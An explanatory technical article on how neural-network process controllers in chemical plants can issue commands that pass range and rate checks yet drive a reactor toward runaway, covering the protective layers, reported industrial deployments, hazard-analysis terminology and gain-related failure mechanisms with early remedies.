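# Plausible but wrong outputs from neural process controllers

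## Neural networks in plant control and the layers that protect the plant

A neural process controller is a neural network that helps run an industrial process, such as a chemical reactor, a refinery column or a water treatment works. It takes measurements from the plant and outputs either commands, such as a valve position or a target temperature, or predictions that other software uses to calculate commands. A plausible but wrong output is a command that passes every check on its value and rate of change but, in the plant's current state, moves the plant toward a hazard. Whether such a command does harm depends on where the network sits in the control system and on the protective layers between its output and the equipment.

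### One vessel and its controls

In one example of process control, a chemical reaction in a stirred tank gives off heat, and cooling water running through a jacket around the tank carries it away. A sensor measures the tank temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the control loop's target value, say 80 °C. When the tank is too warm, the controller opens the cooling-water valve further. The tank temperature is the controlled variable, which the controller is meant to hold at the setpoint, and the valve opening is the manipulated variable, which the controller sets. Anything else that changes the temperature, such as a warmer feed or a hotter day, is a disturbance.

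Gain is the final change in the controlled variable per unit change in the manipulated variable, including its sign. If opening the cooling valve by another 10 percentage points lowers the tank temperature by 5 °C once it settles, the gain is −0.5 °C per percentage point. The minus sign means that the temperature falls as the valve opens. A controller built on a positive gain would close the valve on an overheating tank. The size of the gain also varies with the state of the plant. Opening a valve that is already almost wide open adds little cooling, so the gain shrinks toward zero as the valve nears fully open.

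Most plants use several layers of controllers. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes a regulatory layer at the bottom that acts within seconds, typically with PID control. PID control sets the valve from the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Above this layer, a model predictive controller steers the process toward its setpoints, and an optimiser at the top recalculates the most profitable setpoints every few hours or days. A supervisory controller is one that chooses setpoints for the loops below it and does not move valves directly. In most large plants, the basic loops and the operators' screens run on a distributed control system (DCS).

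Two further tools come up wherever engineers try to check a controller. A first-principles model is a model built from mass balances, energy balances and reaction rates, with few or no relations fitted freely to data. For the tank, its core is an energy balance:

$$V\rho c\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q_{\text{reaction}} + Q_{\text{feed}} - UA\,(T - T_c)$$

The left side is the rate at which the contents store heat (volume times density times heat capacity times the rate of temperature change). The right side has terms for the heat from the reaction, the net heat from the feed, and the heat passing through the wall to coolant at temperature T<sub>c</sub>, where U is the heat transfer coefficient and A is the wall area. A state estimator is an algorithm that infers the plant's state from a model and several measurements. In the tank, it could infer how much unreacted material has built up, even if no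 instrument measures it.

Himmel and colleagues note that first-principles models can work well outside past operating conditions if their assumptions are sound. However, these models require deep process knowledge and are costly to build and maintain. Models fitted to data take less effort, but plant records may no longer describe a plant whose equipment has fouled, aged or been redesigned.

### Three positions for a neural network

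A network can replace the controller outright, in which case engineers call it a policy. For example, it might read the tank temperature, feed flow and coolant temperature, and output a valve opening. Himmel and colleagues point out that learning a policy skips the step of modelling the plant for the controller's use. In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, usually on a simulator. In imitation learning, it copies the actions of an operator or another controller. Some teams train a network to reproduce an existing control law that takes too long to compute on plant hardware.

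The network can instead serve as the process model inside a predictive controller. Model predictive control works by repeated forecasting. At each step the controller starts from the current state of the plant, considers possible sequences of future commands, and uses the model to predict where each would lead. It picks the sequence that solves a problem of this form (simplified here from the version in Himmel and colleagues):

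$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{l=1}^{N} \|\hat{x}_l - x_s\|_Q + \|u_{l-1} - u_s\|_S$$

Here x̂<sub>l</sub> is the predicted state l steps ahead, u<sub>l−1</sub> is the command that leads to it, x<sub>s</sub> and u<sub>s</sub> are the desired state and command, and Q and S weight the deviations from those desired values. The commands and the predicted states must also stay within set limits. The controller applies only the first command of the best sequence, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. The temperature limit in this calculation applies to the predicted temperature, so the real temperature can break the limit if the network's prediction is wrong.

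As a supervisory controller, the network chooses setpoints for the conventional loops that move the valves. It might raise the tank's temperature setpoint from 80 to 84 °C to speed up the reaction, and the PID loop would then adjust the cooling valve until the tank settled at 84 °C. The network can still bring the tank to a bad temperature, because the loop drives the tank toward whatever setpoint it receives.

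Researchers have begun testing language-model agents in this supervisory role, and a later section describes their experiments. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and counterparts in six other countries, sorts uses of AI by plant level, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. It places predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5. Because language models can fabricate plausible but false answers, it says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

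### The protective layers

Five layers can prevent a controller's command from causing an accident. The table lists them in the order they act, with invented numbers for the cooled tank.

| Layer | What it reads | What it can do | On the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | The command | Cut the command back to a fixed upper or lower limit | Hold the valve between 10 and 90 percent open |
| Rate limit | The command and the previous one | Shorten the step to a fixed maximum change in a given time | Allow 2 percentage points a minute |
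| Reasonableness check | A measurement or command, its recent history, sometimes a second signal | Reject a value that is out of range, changing too fast, stuck, or inconsistent with the second signal | Reject a temperature reading that has stayed frozen for an hour |
| Alarm with operator response | Usually one measurement, against a threshold | Alert an operator, who can change a setpoint, take over the valve or stop the unit | Sound at 90 °C |
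| Safety instrumented system | Its own sensors | Shut equipment down through its own logic and valves | Stop the feed at 100 °C |

The clamp and the rate limit don't use measurements from the tank, so they pass the same valve position at 80 °C and at 95 °C. Reasonableness checks use more information, but each simple rule catches only the inconsistency its designer specified. The alarm and the safety system monitor the process, but they respond only when it reaches a threshold.

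When a check rejects a command, the control system needs a fallback, which may be the last accepted command, a fixed valve position or the output of a conventional controller. CISA asks operators to have failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and to define the thresholds that trigger the return.

Case sheets from 2021 on the website of Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency describe a design with most of these layers. The oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks were building a system to send operating parameters straight to a plant. The design limits the system's output to a range considered safe for operation. A separate mechanism, such as monitoring with rule-based indicators, can overwrite the output. Interlocks (fixed rules that force or block an action when a condition holds) and alarms work independently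 of the learned system. The learned system must also report when the plant is outside the range of its training data, and the sheets set a separate goal of limiting how often it wrongly reports that the plant is inside that range.

The alarm layer depends on the operator having time to respond. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association recommends no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, but plants can far exceed that. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* reports that the control system at Romania's largest refinery produced more than 2 million alarms a month in normal operation, or roughly 46 a minute across the site. After a clean-up with software from Emerson, which supplied the figures, the count fell below 50,000 a month, or a little over one a minute. Before the clean-up, an operator had little chance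 of picking out the one alarm that pointed to a bad command.

### Where learned controllers run today

Public accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe learned controllers that directly operate process equipment at a few sites. Nearly all the information comes from owners and vendors, who have products or reputations to promote and often call a system "AI" without saying what type of model it uses.

The longest record is from a butadiene distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with support from the supplier Yokogawa, reports that the two companies trained a reinforcement-learning controller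 for this task on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the accepted values into the DCS by hand. The controller then began moving the valves itself, and from 17 January to 21 February 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product. The plant formally adopted it in 2023, after almost a year of further field testing (Yokogawa, 2023). According to Yoshiro Sakura, who manages the production technology department at ENEOS Materials, the controller has run for more than four years without model-related problems and cut steam use by about 40 percent compared with manual control.

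The controller works within rule-based limits, the DCS alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch the controller off and return to normal DCS operation. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The moves turned out well, and the operators have since grown comfortable with the AI. But operators are also a protective layer, and once they are used to surprising commands turning out well, they have less reason to question a wrong one.

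This controller may not count as neural. Its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, is a kernel method, which typically computes its output from similarity to stored examples. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) contrasts it with deep learning. The controller runs on a separate station that exchanges data with the DCS. Like a neural policy, it derives its commands from a learned relation that engineers cannot read as a set of balances, and this is the feature that matters most for safety.

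A second, larger case is the ENEOS refinery at Kawasaki, where an AI system has run a butadiene extraction unit continuously since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). In January 2024, ENEOS and Preferred Networks extended continuous operation to an atmospheric distillation unit, which makes the first separation of crude oil. That system monitors 24 key operating factors and adjusts 13 valves at once, on a unit with as many as 930 sensors, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as in regular operation. The earlier FDMA sheet on the ENEOS project describes supervised regression that predicts future product properties and flows from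 process data. This is closest to the predictive-model position, though the sheet does not name a neural network.

Automatic valve control has spread within the company more slowly than the headlines suggest. *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group* (ENEOS Holdings, 2026) describes a plan for AI-based maintenance systems at nine refineries but does not mention extending automatic valve control to them.

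At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents using Yokogawa's algorithm control acid gas removal, the step that strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes the control as direct and autonomous. Engineers introduced it in three phases and connected the agents to the existing control system to keep its safety functions. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the deployment was still under detailed evaluation when it was announced.

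Honeywell's Experion Cognition is at an earlier stage. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, in which AI agents make recommendations and automated decisions. In the same announcement, a Honeywell executive describes bringing autonomous control rooms "into production". That overstates the progress, because the demonstration's owner still plans to assess opportunities to scale it up. According to Honeywell, as reported in Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward "autonomous control rooms" with Borouge Pilot* (2026), early pilots predicted abnormal events 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm, and an operator or an automated system could then respond.

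Other plants keep a person between the model and the process. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, uses AI models at Marl and Antwerp that combine learned relations with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates. The models draw on more than a million pre-calculated simulations and recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review each recommendation before they change anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6 percent after operators received a dashboard based on the models. Evonik is now developing a way to transfer the results to its control systems automatically, which would remove the routine human review. CISA advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice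 them.

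## What "plausible" and "wrong" mean for a control command

Whether a command is plausible depends on the checks applied to it, and whether it is right depends on the state of the plant. The number sent to the valve is not enough to judge either, so each word needs its own definition.

### Two separate tests

The cooled tank has a clamp of 10 to 90 percent on its valve opening and a rate limit of 2 percentage points a minute. A command that moves the valve from 41 to 40 percent is plausible because it passes both checks. If an engineer adds a rule that rejects any opening below 60 percent while the tank is above 90 °C, the same command becomes implausible above that temperature. A claim that a command looked plausible therefore means little without the list of checks.

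Whether the command is wrong depends on the state of the tank and on the hazard in question, here a runaway reaction that takes the tank past 100 °C. Suppose the reaction gives off 500 kW at 80 °C, doubling with every 10 °C of warming. The jacket removes 50 kW for each degree the tank is warmer than the coolant, and a 40 percent valve opening keeps the coolant at 70 °C. At 80 °C the jacket removes all 500 kW, so 40 percent is the right opening. At 95 °C the same opening is wrong, because the reaction gives off about 1,410 kW, the jacket removes only 1,250 kW, and the tank heats faster and faster.

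The phrase "toward a hazard" needs some care. During start-up the tank warms from 20 to 80 °C and gets closer to 100 °C every minute, yet nothing is wrong. A more workable test is to ask what would happen if the command stayed in force for a stated period, such as two hours. The period matters because a strong correction that suits a hot tank would chill it too far if it lasted all day. In symbols:

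$$\text{plausible: } c_i(u_t, z_t) = \text{pass for every check } i$$

$$\text{wrong: } T(t+s) > T_{\max} \text{ for some } s \le \tau$$

Here u<sub>t</sub> is the command and z<sub>t</sub> is any other input to the checks, such as the previous command. T(t+s) is the temperature the tank would reach, starting from its present state, if the command were held for a time s. T<sub>max</sub> is the limit and τ is the stated period. The second definition depends on the plant's state, but the first does so only if a check uses that state.

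Control engineers often use "error" to mean a deviation from the true, specified or theoretically correct value, which is the definition in *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC). This definition suits a thermometer reading, because the tank has one true temperature. It suits a valve command less well, because a valve usually has a range of acceptable openings, and a command can be far from the best one without being dangerous.

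### Coarse and subtle errors in hazard analysis

Software safety engineers faced this problem long before neural controllers. The process industries used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), in which a team works through a plant's drawings and uses guide words such as "more" or "less" to identify how each flow could depart from the designer's intention. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, adapted HAZOP to computers. His method, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), examines flows of information instead of liquid. Each transmission should deliver a particular value at a particular time, and analysts ask what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value.

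At first, Pumfrey divided wrong values into "coarse" errors, which the recipient can detect, and "subtle" errors, which it cannot. He took the terms from a 1990 classification by Bondavalli and Simoncini because it covered detectability. For a number read from a sensor, a coarse error was out of range and a subtle one was incorrect but in range. For a number written to a device, he marked the coarse category as not applicable, so every wrong valve command counted as subtle. A likely reason is that an ordinary valve cannot check whether the position it receives is correct.

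In a trial on an aircraft subsystem at British Aerospace, engineers couldn't always tell whether "undetectable" meant that no mechanism could ever catch the error or that the proposed design missed it. A later study of a braking system showed that missing and mistimed messages can also be detectable or undetectable. Pumfrey therefore settled on a single guide word, "value", and moved detectability to a separate step, in which analysts first ask whether anyone could devise a way to detect the error and then whether the design contains one. The definition of a plausible but wrong output concerns the checks a plant actually has, so a better check might still catch such an output.

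Reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a related need. They wanted to know all the ways a digital safety system in a nuclear plant could fail. For the NRC's *Research Information Letter 1002*, staff interviewed experts, reviewed more than 150 documents and merged eleven published or proposed sets of failure modes into one set of nine:

- no output on demand
- output without demand
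- an incorrect output value
- output at the wrong time
- output that lasts too short or too long a time
- intermittent output
- output that flutters
- interference with another system
- arbitrary behaviour in a distributed system, which engineers call Byzantine

A plausible but wrong output falls mainly under "incorrect output value", which covers values that are too high, too low or stuck at the previous value. The category doesn't distinguish values that a range check would catch from those it would pass. NRC staff note that an inspector can observe the physical state of a failed relay, but needs extra information, such as the run-time history, to tell whether a digital output had the wrong value.

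The nine modes are not a complete list, and the NRC staff don't claim that they are. Michael Holloway of NASA told them that for any moderately complex system "you can never be sure" of having a comprehensive set. The staff also learned that a digital system can behave in unintended ways without any failure. This is usually what happens when a neural controller sends a bad command. The computer is working properly and the network has correctly calculated the output from its weights, so a maintenance engineer would find nothing broken.

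Lists made for protection systems are even less suited to this error. The NRC staff reproduce an interim list from the task group behind the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Failure Modes Taxonomy for Reliability Assessment of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2015). The list has seven modes, including failure to actuate and spurious actuation, but none is a wrong value within the normal range. A protection system mostly either trips the equipment or leaves it running, whereas a controller can set a valve anywhere between its limits.

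### Neighbouring kinds of error

Several other errors are easy to confuse with a plausible but wrong output. The table gives examples for the tank, which starts at 80 °C with the valve 40 percent open.

| Error | Example | Passes the clamp and rate limit? | Leads toward a runaway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-range output | The network commands 120 percent | No | Depends on the fallback |
| Wrong but harmless output | The network commands 42 percent when 40 is best | Yes | No, the tank settles about 1 °C cooler |
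| False measurement | The thermometer shows 80 °C while the tank is at 95 °C, and the network keeps the valve at 40 percent | Yes | Yes |
| Badly chosen objective | Engineers reward only a fast reaction, and the network gradually closes the valve to 34 percent | Yes | Yes |

An out-of-range output is implausible, but a clamp can make it plausible before it reaches the plant. The clamp normally cuts a command of 120 percent back to 90 percent instead of discarding it, so everything downstream receives an ordinary value. That value may still be wrong if the tank needed little cooling.

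A harmless error passes the checks but does not lead to a hazard. SHARD analysts record such a deviation as non-hazardous and give a reason. They also consider whether its effects would differ in another operating mode, because a small error that is harmless in normal running could matter during start-up.

A command based on a false measurement does meet the definition, because the tank responds to the valve position regardless of why it was chosen, but the network is not at fault. Pumfrey describes a similar case in which a program uses out-of-date data, so its output is mathematically correct for the input but no longer matches the real world. To find the source of the error, an engineer can ask whether the command would have been right if the reading had been accurate. If so, the plant needs a better sensor or a check on the sensor, and retraining the network won't help.

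A network that follows its objective perfectly can still send a plausible but wrong command if the objective was badly chosen. In the table's example, the network does what its engineers rewarded, and the tank overheats. That command is wrong by Pumfrey's standard, which judges safety against the intent of a system, meaning what safety really requires, because the specification may itself be faulty. If the objective had only wasted steam, the command would be poor but not wrong in the sense used here.

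### Three hard cases

Suppose the network's computer hangs while the valve is at its normal opening of 40 percent, and the command freezes at that value. The frozen command passes the clamp, and it passes the rate limit because it doesn't change. It is also right as long as the tank stays near 80 °C. It becomes wrong if a disturbance pushes the tank above 90 °C, because the reaction then gives off more heat than the jacket removes.

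In SHARD terms this begins as an omission, because no new command arrives. But the device keeps the last value written to it, so the omission reaches the plant as a wrong value. Pumfrey calls this a transformation of the deviation. A check for stuck signals might catch it, but a healthy controller on a steady tank can also send the same number for hours. Any fallback that holds the last accepted command has the same weakness.

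A sequence of valve closures can be dangerous even if each would be harmless alone. Suppose each 2-point closure warms the coolant by 0.4 °C. The network closes the valve from 40 to 38 percent, and the tank settles at about 81.5 °C. It then closes the valve to 36 percent, and the tank settles at about 84 °C. After a third closure, to 34 percent, the reaction gives off more heat than the jacket removes at every temperature, so the reaction runs away. All three closures are the same size and pass the same rate limit.

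The definition handles this case because it refers to the plant's current state. When the valve is already at 36 percent, closing it to 34 percent is wrong, although a single 2-point closure from 40 percent would have been harmless. An analyst who tests every step from normal conditions would miss the error. SHARD treats several errors in a row as separate events, so its users have to trace the combined effect themselves. One of the 2026 experiments described in a later section measured how well automated checks handle such steps.

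A command can be wrong only because another valve has failed. Suppose a supply valve upstream sticks partly closed, so that opening the cooling valve to 40 percent now gives coolant at 72 °C instead of 70 °C. The tank can no longer reach a steady temperature, and it overheats. Opening the cooling valve to 50 percent would bring the coolant back to 70 °C. The 40 percent command is wrong even if the network has no signal from the supply valve, because the plant's state includes the condition of its equipment.

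As this last case shows, the definition of a wrong command must also require that some other permitted command, or sequence of commands, would have avoided the hazard. If the supply valve fails completely, the tank may overheat at any opening the controller can choose, and calling every possible command wrong would be pointless. Engineers describe the boundary with a control invariant set, the plant states from which some permitted sequence of commands keeps the plant within its safety limits indefinitely. Once the plant is outside that set, only something beyond the controller, such as the safety instrumented system, can prevent the accident.

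### Why a check on the command alone must sometimes fail

The hard cases have a common cause, which a short argument makes precise. It applies to any check that sees only the commands, however clever its rule:

1. The check gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same record of commands, because it has no other input.
2. There are two plant states in which the same command is right in one and wrong in the other.
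3. The controller can send that command in both states, after the same record of earlier commands.
4. Therefore the check gives the same verdict in both states, and in one of them the verdict is mistaken.

The problem is clearest when the two states need opposite commands. A tank at 95 °C needs more cooling, while one that has fallen to 65 °C needs less because unreacted feed is building up in it and could later react all at once. Opening the valve from 40 to 42 percent helps the hot tank and harms the cold one. If the check accepts this command, it lets the error through in the cold tank, but if it rejects the command, it blocks the cooling that the hot tank needs.

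One could object to the second premise because some plants have a band of commands that are safe in every state they will ever reach, and a clamp set to that band is enough. The tank has no such band if it needs an opening when cold that would let it run away when hot. Even where a band exists, it may be too narrow for the controller to do much useful work.

A different objection to the third premise is that a controller that works well leaves traces of the plant's state in its commands. If the valve has been opening for ten minutes, the tank has probably been hot, so a check that uses past commands could tell the two states apart. But a frozen controller issues the same commands whether the tank is hot or cold, so this inference depends on the controller responding properly to the tank, which is what the check is supposed to verify.

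Under this argument, a check can still be right most of the time. Suppose the command is wrong in 1 of every 1,000 cases where a particular record of commands appears. A check that always accepts that record is right 999 times in 1,000 but misses every dangerous command. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that such a check improves safety.

If the check also receives a measurement from the plant, it can distinguish some of these states. With the tank temperature, it can treat 95 °C and 65 °C differently. It still can't distinguish two states that give the same values for every signal it receives. For example, two tanks can have the same valve opening and temperature but hold very different amounts of unreacted material. To tell them apart, the check needs either an instrument that measures the unreacted material or a model that can infer it from other measurements.

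## How a neural controller comes to give a wrong command that looks normal

A controller that calculates its commands from a model uses the model's gain to determine which way to move a valve and how far. If the model is a neural network that has learned the wrong gain, the controller can do its calculation correctly and still send a wrong command. The valve movement looks normal but has an unexpected effect on the plant.

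*The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* (Turner and Guiver, 2003) lists most of the ways a neural controller comes to give a wrong command that looks normal: gains with the wrong sign, gains near zero, poor predictions outside the training data, and gains that are too similar across several valves. Turner and Guiver worked for Aspen Technology, a software vendor that sold an alternative to neural networks, but anyone can check these mechanisms with simple arithmetic.

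### A gain with the wrong sign

In a gain inversion, the model's gain has the opposite sign to the plant's. In an illustrative reactor with invented numbers, opening the coolant valve by 1 percent cools the reactor by 2 °C once the temperature settles, so the true gain is −2 °C per percent. The network has learned a gain of +0.5 °C per percent. The control system allows valve moves of up to 5 percent.

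1. The reactor is 2 K too hot, so the controller needs a change of −2 K.
2. It divides −2 by the learned gain of +0.5 and gets −4, so it closes the valve by 4 percent.
3. The move passes the 5 percent limit.
4. The reactor responds with its true gain: −2 × −4 = +8 K.

The reactor is now 10 K too hot. The controller calculates a further closure of 20 percent. The limit cuts this to 5 percent, which slows the overheating, but the reactor still warms by another 10 K.

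If K is the true gain, K̂ the learned gain and e the temperature error, one unrestricted move leaves a new error of

$$e_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - \frac{K}{\hat{K}}\right)e$$

Repeated moves shrink the error only if K/K̂ lies between 0 and 2, so the learned gain must have the right sign and be more than half the true size. A learned gain twice the true size still meets both conditions. A review, *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), gives the same conditions for a common scheme in which a network corrects a nominal model. In that scheme, the correction and the command depend on each other, and the conditions ensure that the resulting equation has exactly one solution.

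Predictive controllers usually penalise large moves as well. With a penalty weight s, the best single move for a desired change Δy is

$$\Delta u = \frac{\hat{K}\,\Delta y}{\hat{K}^2 + s}$$

For s = 0.25, the controller in the example closes the valve by 2 percent instead of 4, and the reactor warms by 4 K. The penalty makes the move smaller, but K̂ still determines its sign.

### How plant records produce a false sign

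Engineers usually train these networks on historical records, and most plants were already under control when the records were made. Suppose the old controller opened the coolant valve by 2 percent for every kelvin above the setpoint. If a warmer feed would heat the reactor by 5 K on its own, the reactor ends up only 1 K too hot with the valve 2 percent further open, because the extra coolant removes 4 K.

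| Warming from the disturbance alone | Extra valve opening | Temperature above setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 K | 2% | 1 K |
| 10 K | 4% | 2 K |
| 15 K | 6% | 3 K |

A network that receives only the last two columns will learn that each extra percent of opening goes with 0.5 K of extra heat, which is the false gain in the example above. This gain is the old controller's rule of 2 percent per kelvin, inverted, and it has nothing to do with how coolant affects the reactor.

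Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data*, explain the general case. Let y be the measured output, u the command, r the setpoint and v the disturbances. The plant and the controller each impose a relation between u and y:

$$y = Gu + v \qquad\qquad u = C(r - y) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; y = -\frac{1}{C}\,u + r$$

Both relations hold in the same data. If setpoint changes dominate the records, a fitting method tends to find the plant's gain G. If disturbances dominate, it tends to find −1/C, and otherwise it finds a value between the two. In the table C is −2 percent per kelvin, so −1/C is +0.5 kelvin per percent.

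At a continuous metal caster studied by Goodwin and colleagues, a gate valve controls the height of molten metal in a mould. The company fitted models to data from normal operation and used them to design a new controller, which performed very poorly. The models were close to the negative inverse of the old controller. In a later experiment, engineers added a test signal to the controller's output and fitted a model only to the data at the test frequencies, discarding most of what they had recorded. This model closely matched the theoretical one.

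The models at the caster were linear, but neural networks have the same problem. *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints* (Hartman, Piche and Gerules, 2006), a patent assigned to the software company Pavilion Technologies, describes a stirred tank in which a controller adds acid to hold the pH constant. Acid lowers pH, so the true gain is negative. But the controller adds more acid whenever the pH rises, so acid and pH rise together in the data.

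A routine accuracy test on held-back records won't reveal the problem. The same controller was running when those records were made, so the false relation predicts them well. The relation breaks down once the network's own commands start moving the valve, because the valve then no longer follows the old controller's rule.

### Gains near zero

The old controller can also hide the gain. If it corrects for accumulated error, as PID controllers usually do, the temperature returns to the setpoint after every disturbance. Records taken after the temperature settles then show many valve positions at nearly the same temperature, so the valve appears to have no effect on it.

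Turner and Guiver argue that neural networks produce such regions even without bad data. In a network built from tanh functions, which level off at −1 and +1, each unit stops responding once its input is large, so its contribution to the gain falls to zero. They say no training method can remove this property. ReLU networks, which are now common, needn't flatten out this way, but they continue in a straight line whose slope may be wrong.

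Suppose the controller for the reactor with a true gain of −2 has learned a gain of −0.05, which has the correct sign but is far too small. When the reactor is 2 K too hot, the controller calculates an opening of 40 percent, and the limit cuts it to 5 percent. The reactor cools by 10 K and is now 8 K too cold. The controller then makes a 5 percent closure, which leaves the reactor 2 K too hot again, and the cycle repeats without any move exceeding the limit.

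A penalty on moves creates the opposite problem, commands that are too small. With s = 0.25 the controller opens the valve by only 0.4 percent, and the reactor cools by 0.8 K instead of 2 K. If the learned gain falls to −0.005, the opening shrinks to 0.04 percent. When a reactor is starting to run away, the valve barely moves, and such a small command does not look suspicious.

### Operating points outside the records

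A network can fit its training data closely and still be wrong elsewhere. The Aspen Technology patent *Computer Method and Apparatus for Constraining a Non-Linear Approximator* (Turner, Guiver and colleagues, 2004) points out that training minimises the prediction error and takes little or no account of the slope of the fitted curve. If the records cover two operating regions with a gap between them, the curve can take almost any path across the gap.

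Predictive controllers often have to make predictions for combinations of inputs that are missing from the plant records. In those records, valve positions and disturbances tend to move together. For example, a tank might run with its valve 40 percent open when the feed is at 20 °C and 60 percent open when the feed is at 40 °C. When the controller considers a larger opening, it typically assumes that the disturbance will stay as it is, so it needs a prediction for a 60 percent opening with feed at 20 °C. Both values are common in the records, but they never occur together. A range check on each input would pass both values.

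The search for the best command makes this worse. The controller picks the command sequence with the best predicted result, and that prediction may be the best only because it is wrong.

Turner (2007), in *Automated product grade transitions*, is most concerned about transitions from one product to another, which he considers the most safety-critical procedures on a manufacturing plant apart from start-up and shutdown. A polymer plant spends most of its time making particular grades and little time switching between them, so its records contain the least data on the periods when a controller has to steer it. Ageing equipment can also make a plant behave differently from its records. Turner and Guiver complain that engineers must then retrain the network, after either collecting months of new data or running costly plant tests.

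Their competitors accepted the basic point. Writing for Pavilion in *Designing Neural Network Gain Models That Extrapolate for NMPC*, Martin says that failure to extrapolate has historically been the best-known drawback of neural network models. He proposes starting from a first-principles model and letting a network modify it, so that equations still govern the predictions where data are missing.

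### Several valves at once

With two valves and two temperatures, the model has four gains, and all four can have the right sign and a reasonable size while their combination is dangerous. Suppose each valve cools its own zone of a reactor and, to a lesser extent, the neighbouring zone. In this illustrative case the true and learned gains, in kelvin per percent, are:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat{K} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -1.8 \\ -1.8 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

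The model overestimates how much each valve cools the other zone. An engineer wants to cool zone 1 by 1 K and leave zone 2 unchanged. The controller should open valve 1 by about 0.7 percent and close valve 2 by about 0.3 percent. Instead, it inverts the learned matrix and opens valve 1 by 2.6 percent and closes valve 2 by 2.4 percent. Zone 1 cools by 2.9 K, and zone 2 warms by 2.1 K.

Both moves are inside a 5 percent limit, and the learned gains would pass a check that requires each to lie between −3 and −0.5. But the model is wrong about what happens when the valves move in opposite directions. Opening one valve by 1 percent and closing the other by 1 percent changes each zone by 1 K, but the model predicts 0.2 K. The learned gain for this move is a fifth of the true gain, below the half that the controller needs, so repeated corrections drive the two zones further apart.

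Turner and Guiver call these correlated gains. As the two rows of the learned matrix become more alike, the calculated moves grow without limit. If −1.8 became −1.99, each valve would have to move by about 50 percent. Turner and Guiver stress that hard-coded limits on gains do not protect the plant, because no single gain is out of range. A more recent patent, *Apparatus and Methods to Build a Reliable Deep Learning Controller*, covers constraints on the ratios between gains as well as on their signs. Here, a ratio constraint that keeps each valve's effect on the other zone below 60 percent of its effect on its own zone would reject the learned matrix.

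### The case against neural networks, and its sponsors

Turner and Guiver concluded from these mechanisms that engineers should never let a neural network affect process equipment directly. Turner's later case study extends this conclusion to networks involved only indirectly in moving valves.

They also argue that engineers hold software to a lower standard than hardware. No plant would buy a control valve that sometimes stuck at random and sometimes moved backwards, then install ordinary valves around it for protection. Yet engineers, they say, accept the equivalent from software when they blend a network with a second model and limit its gains. They claim that every network in industrial control needed such measures, but their only example is a patent filed by Pavilion.

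The vendor's interest matters most for claims like these. Aspen Technology was selling Aspen Apollo, a controller built on the authors' network design. The authors report more than 30 applications in polymer production, but their evidence from a polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, consists of simulated product changes and a favourable quotation from the plant's owner. They do not report any accident caused by a neural controller, or any trial in which both types of controller ran the same unit. Their mathematical points hold without such evidence, but they do not justify "never", because designers can constrain a network's gain.

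### Two early remedies

Pavilion's remedy was to train networks on gains as well as on data. Hartman (2000), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints*, published the method, and the later patent by Hartman and colleagues sets out the steps. An engineer specifies a lower and an upper bound for each gain, often just "negative" or "positive". Training then minimises

$$E = E_D + E_C$$

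where E<sub>D</sub> is the usual error in fitting the data and E<sub>C</sub> is a penalty that grows as the gains go further outside their bounds. The balance between the two terms shifts during training, so that the bounds win if they conflict with the data. For the pH tank, an engineer would require a negative gain and accept a worse fit to the misleading records.

The method also helps when two inputs always rise and fall together. Many sets of gains then fit the records equally well, and the bounds select one that makes physical sense without reducing accuracy. To cover gaps in the records, the training program generates random input points across the operating range and applies only the gain penalty there, because those points have no measured output.

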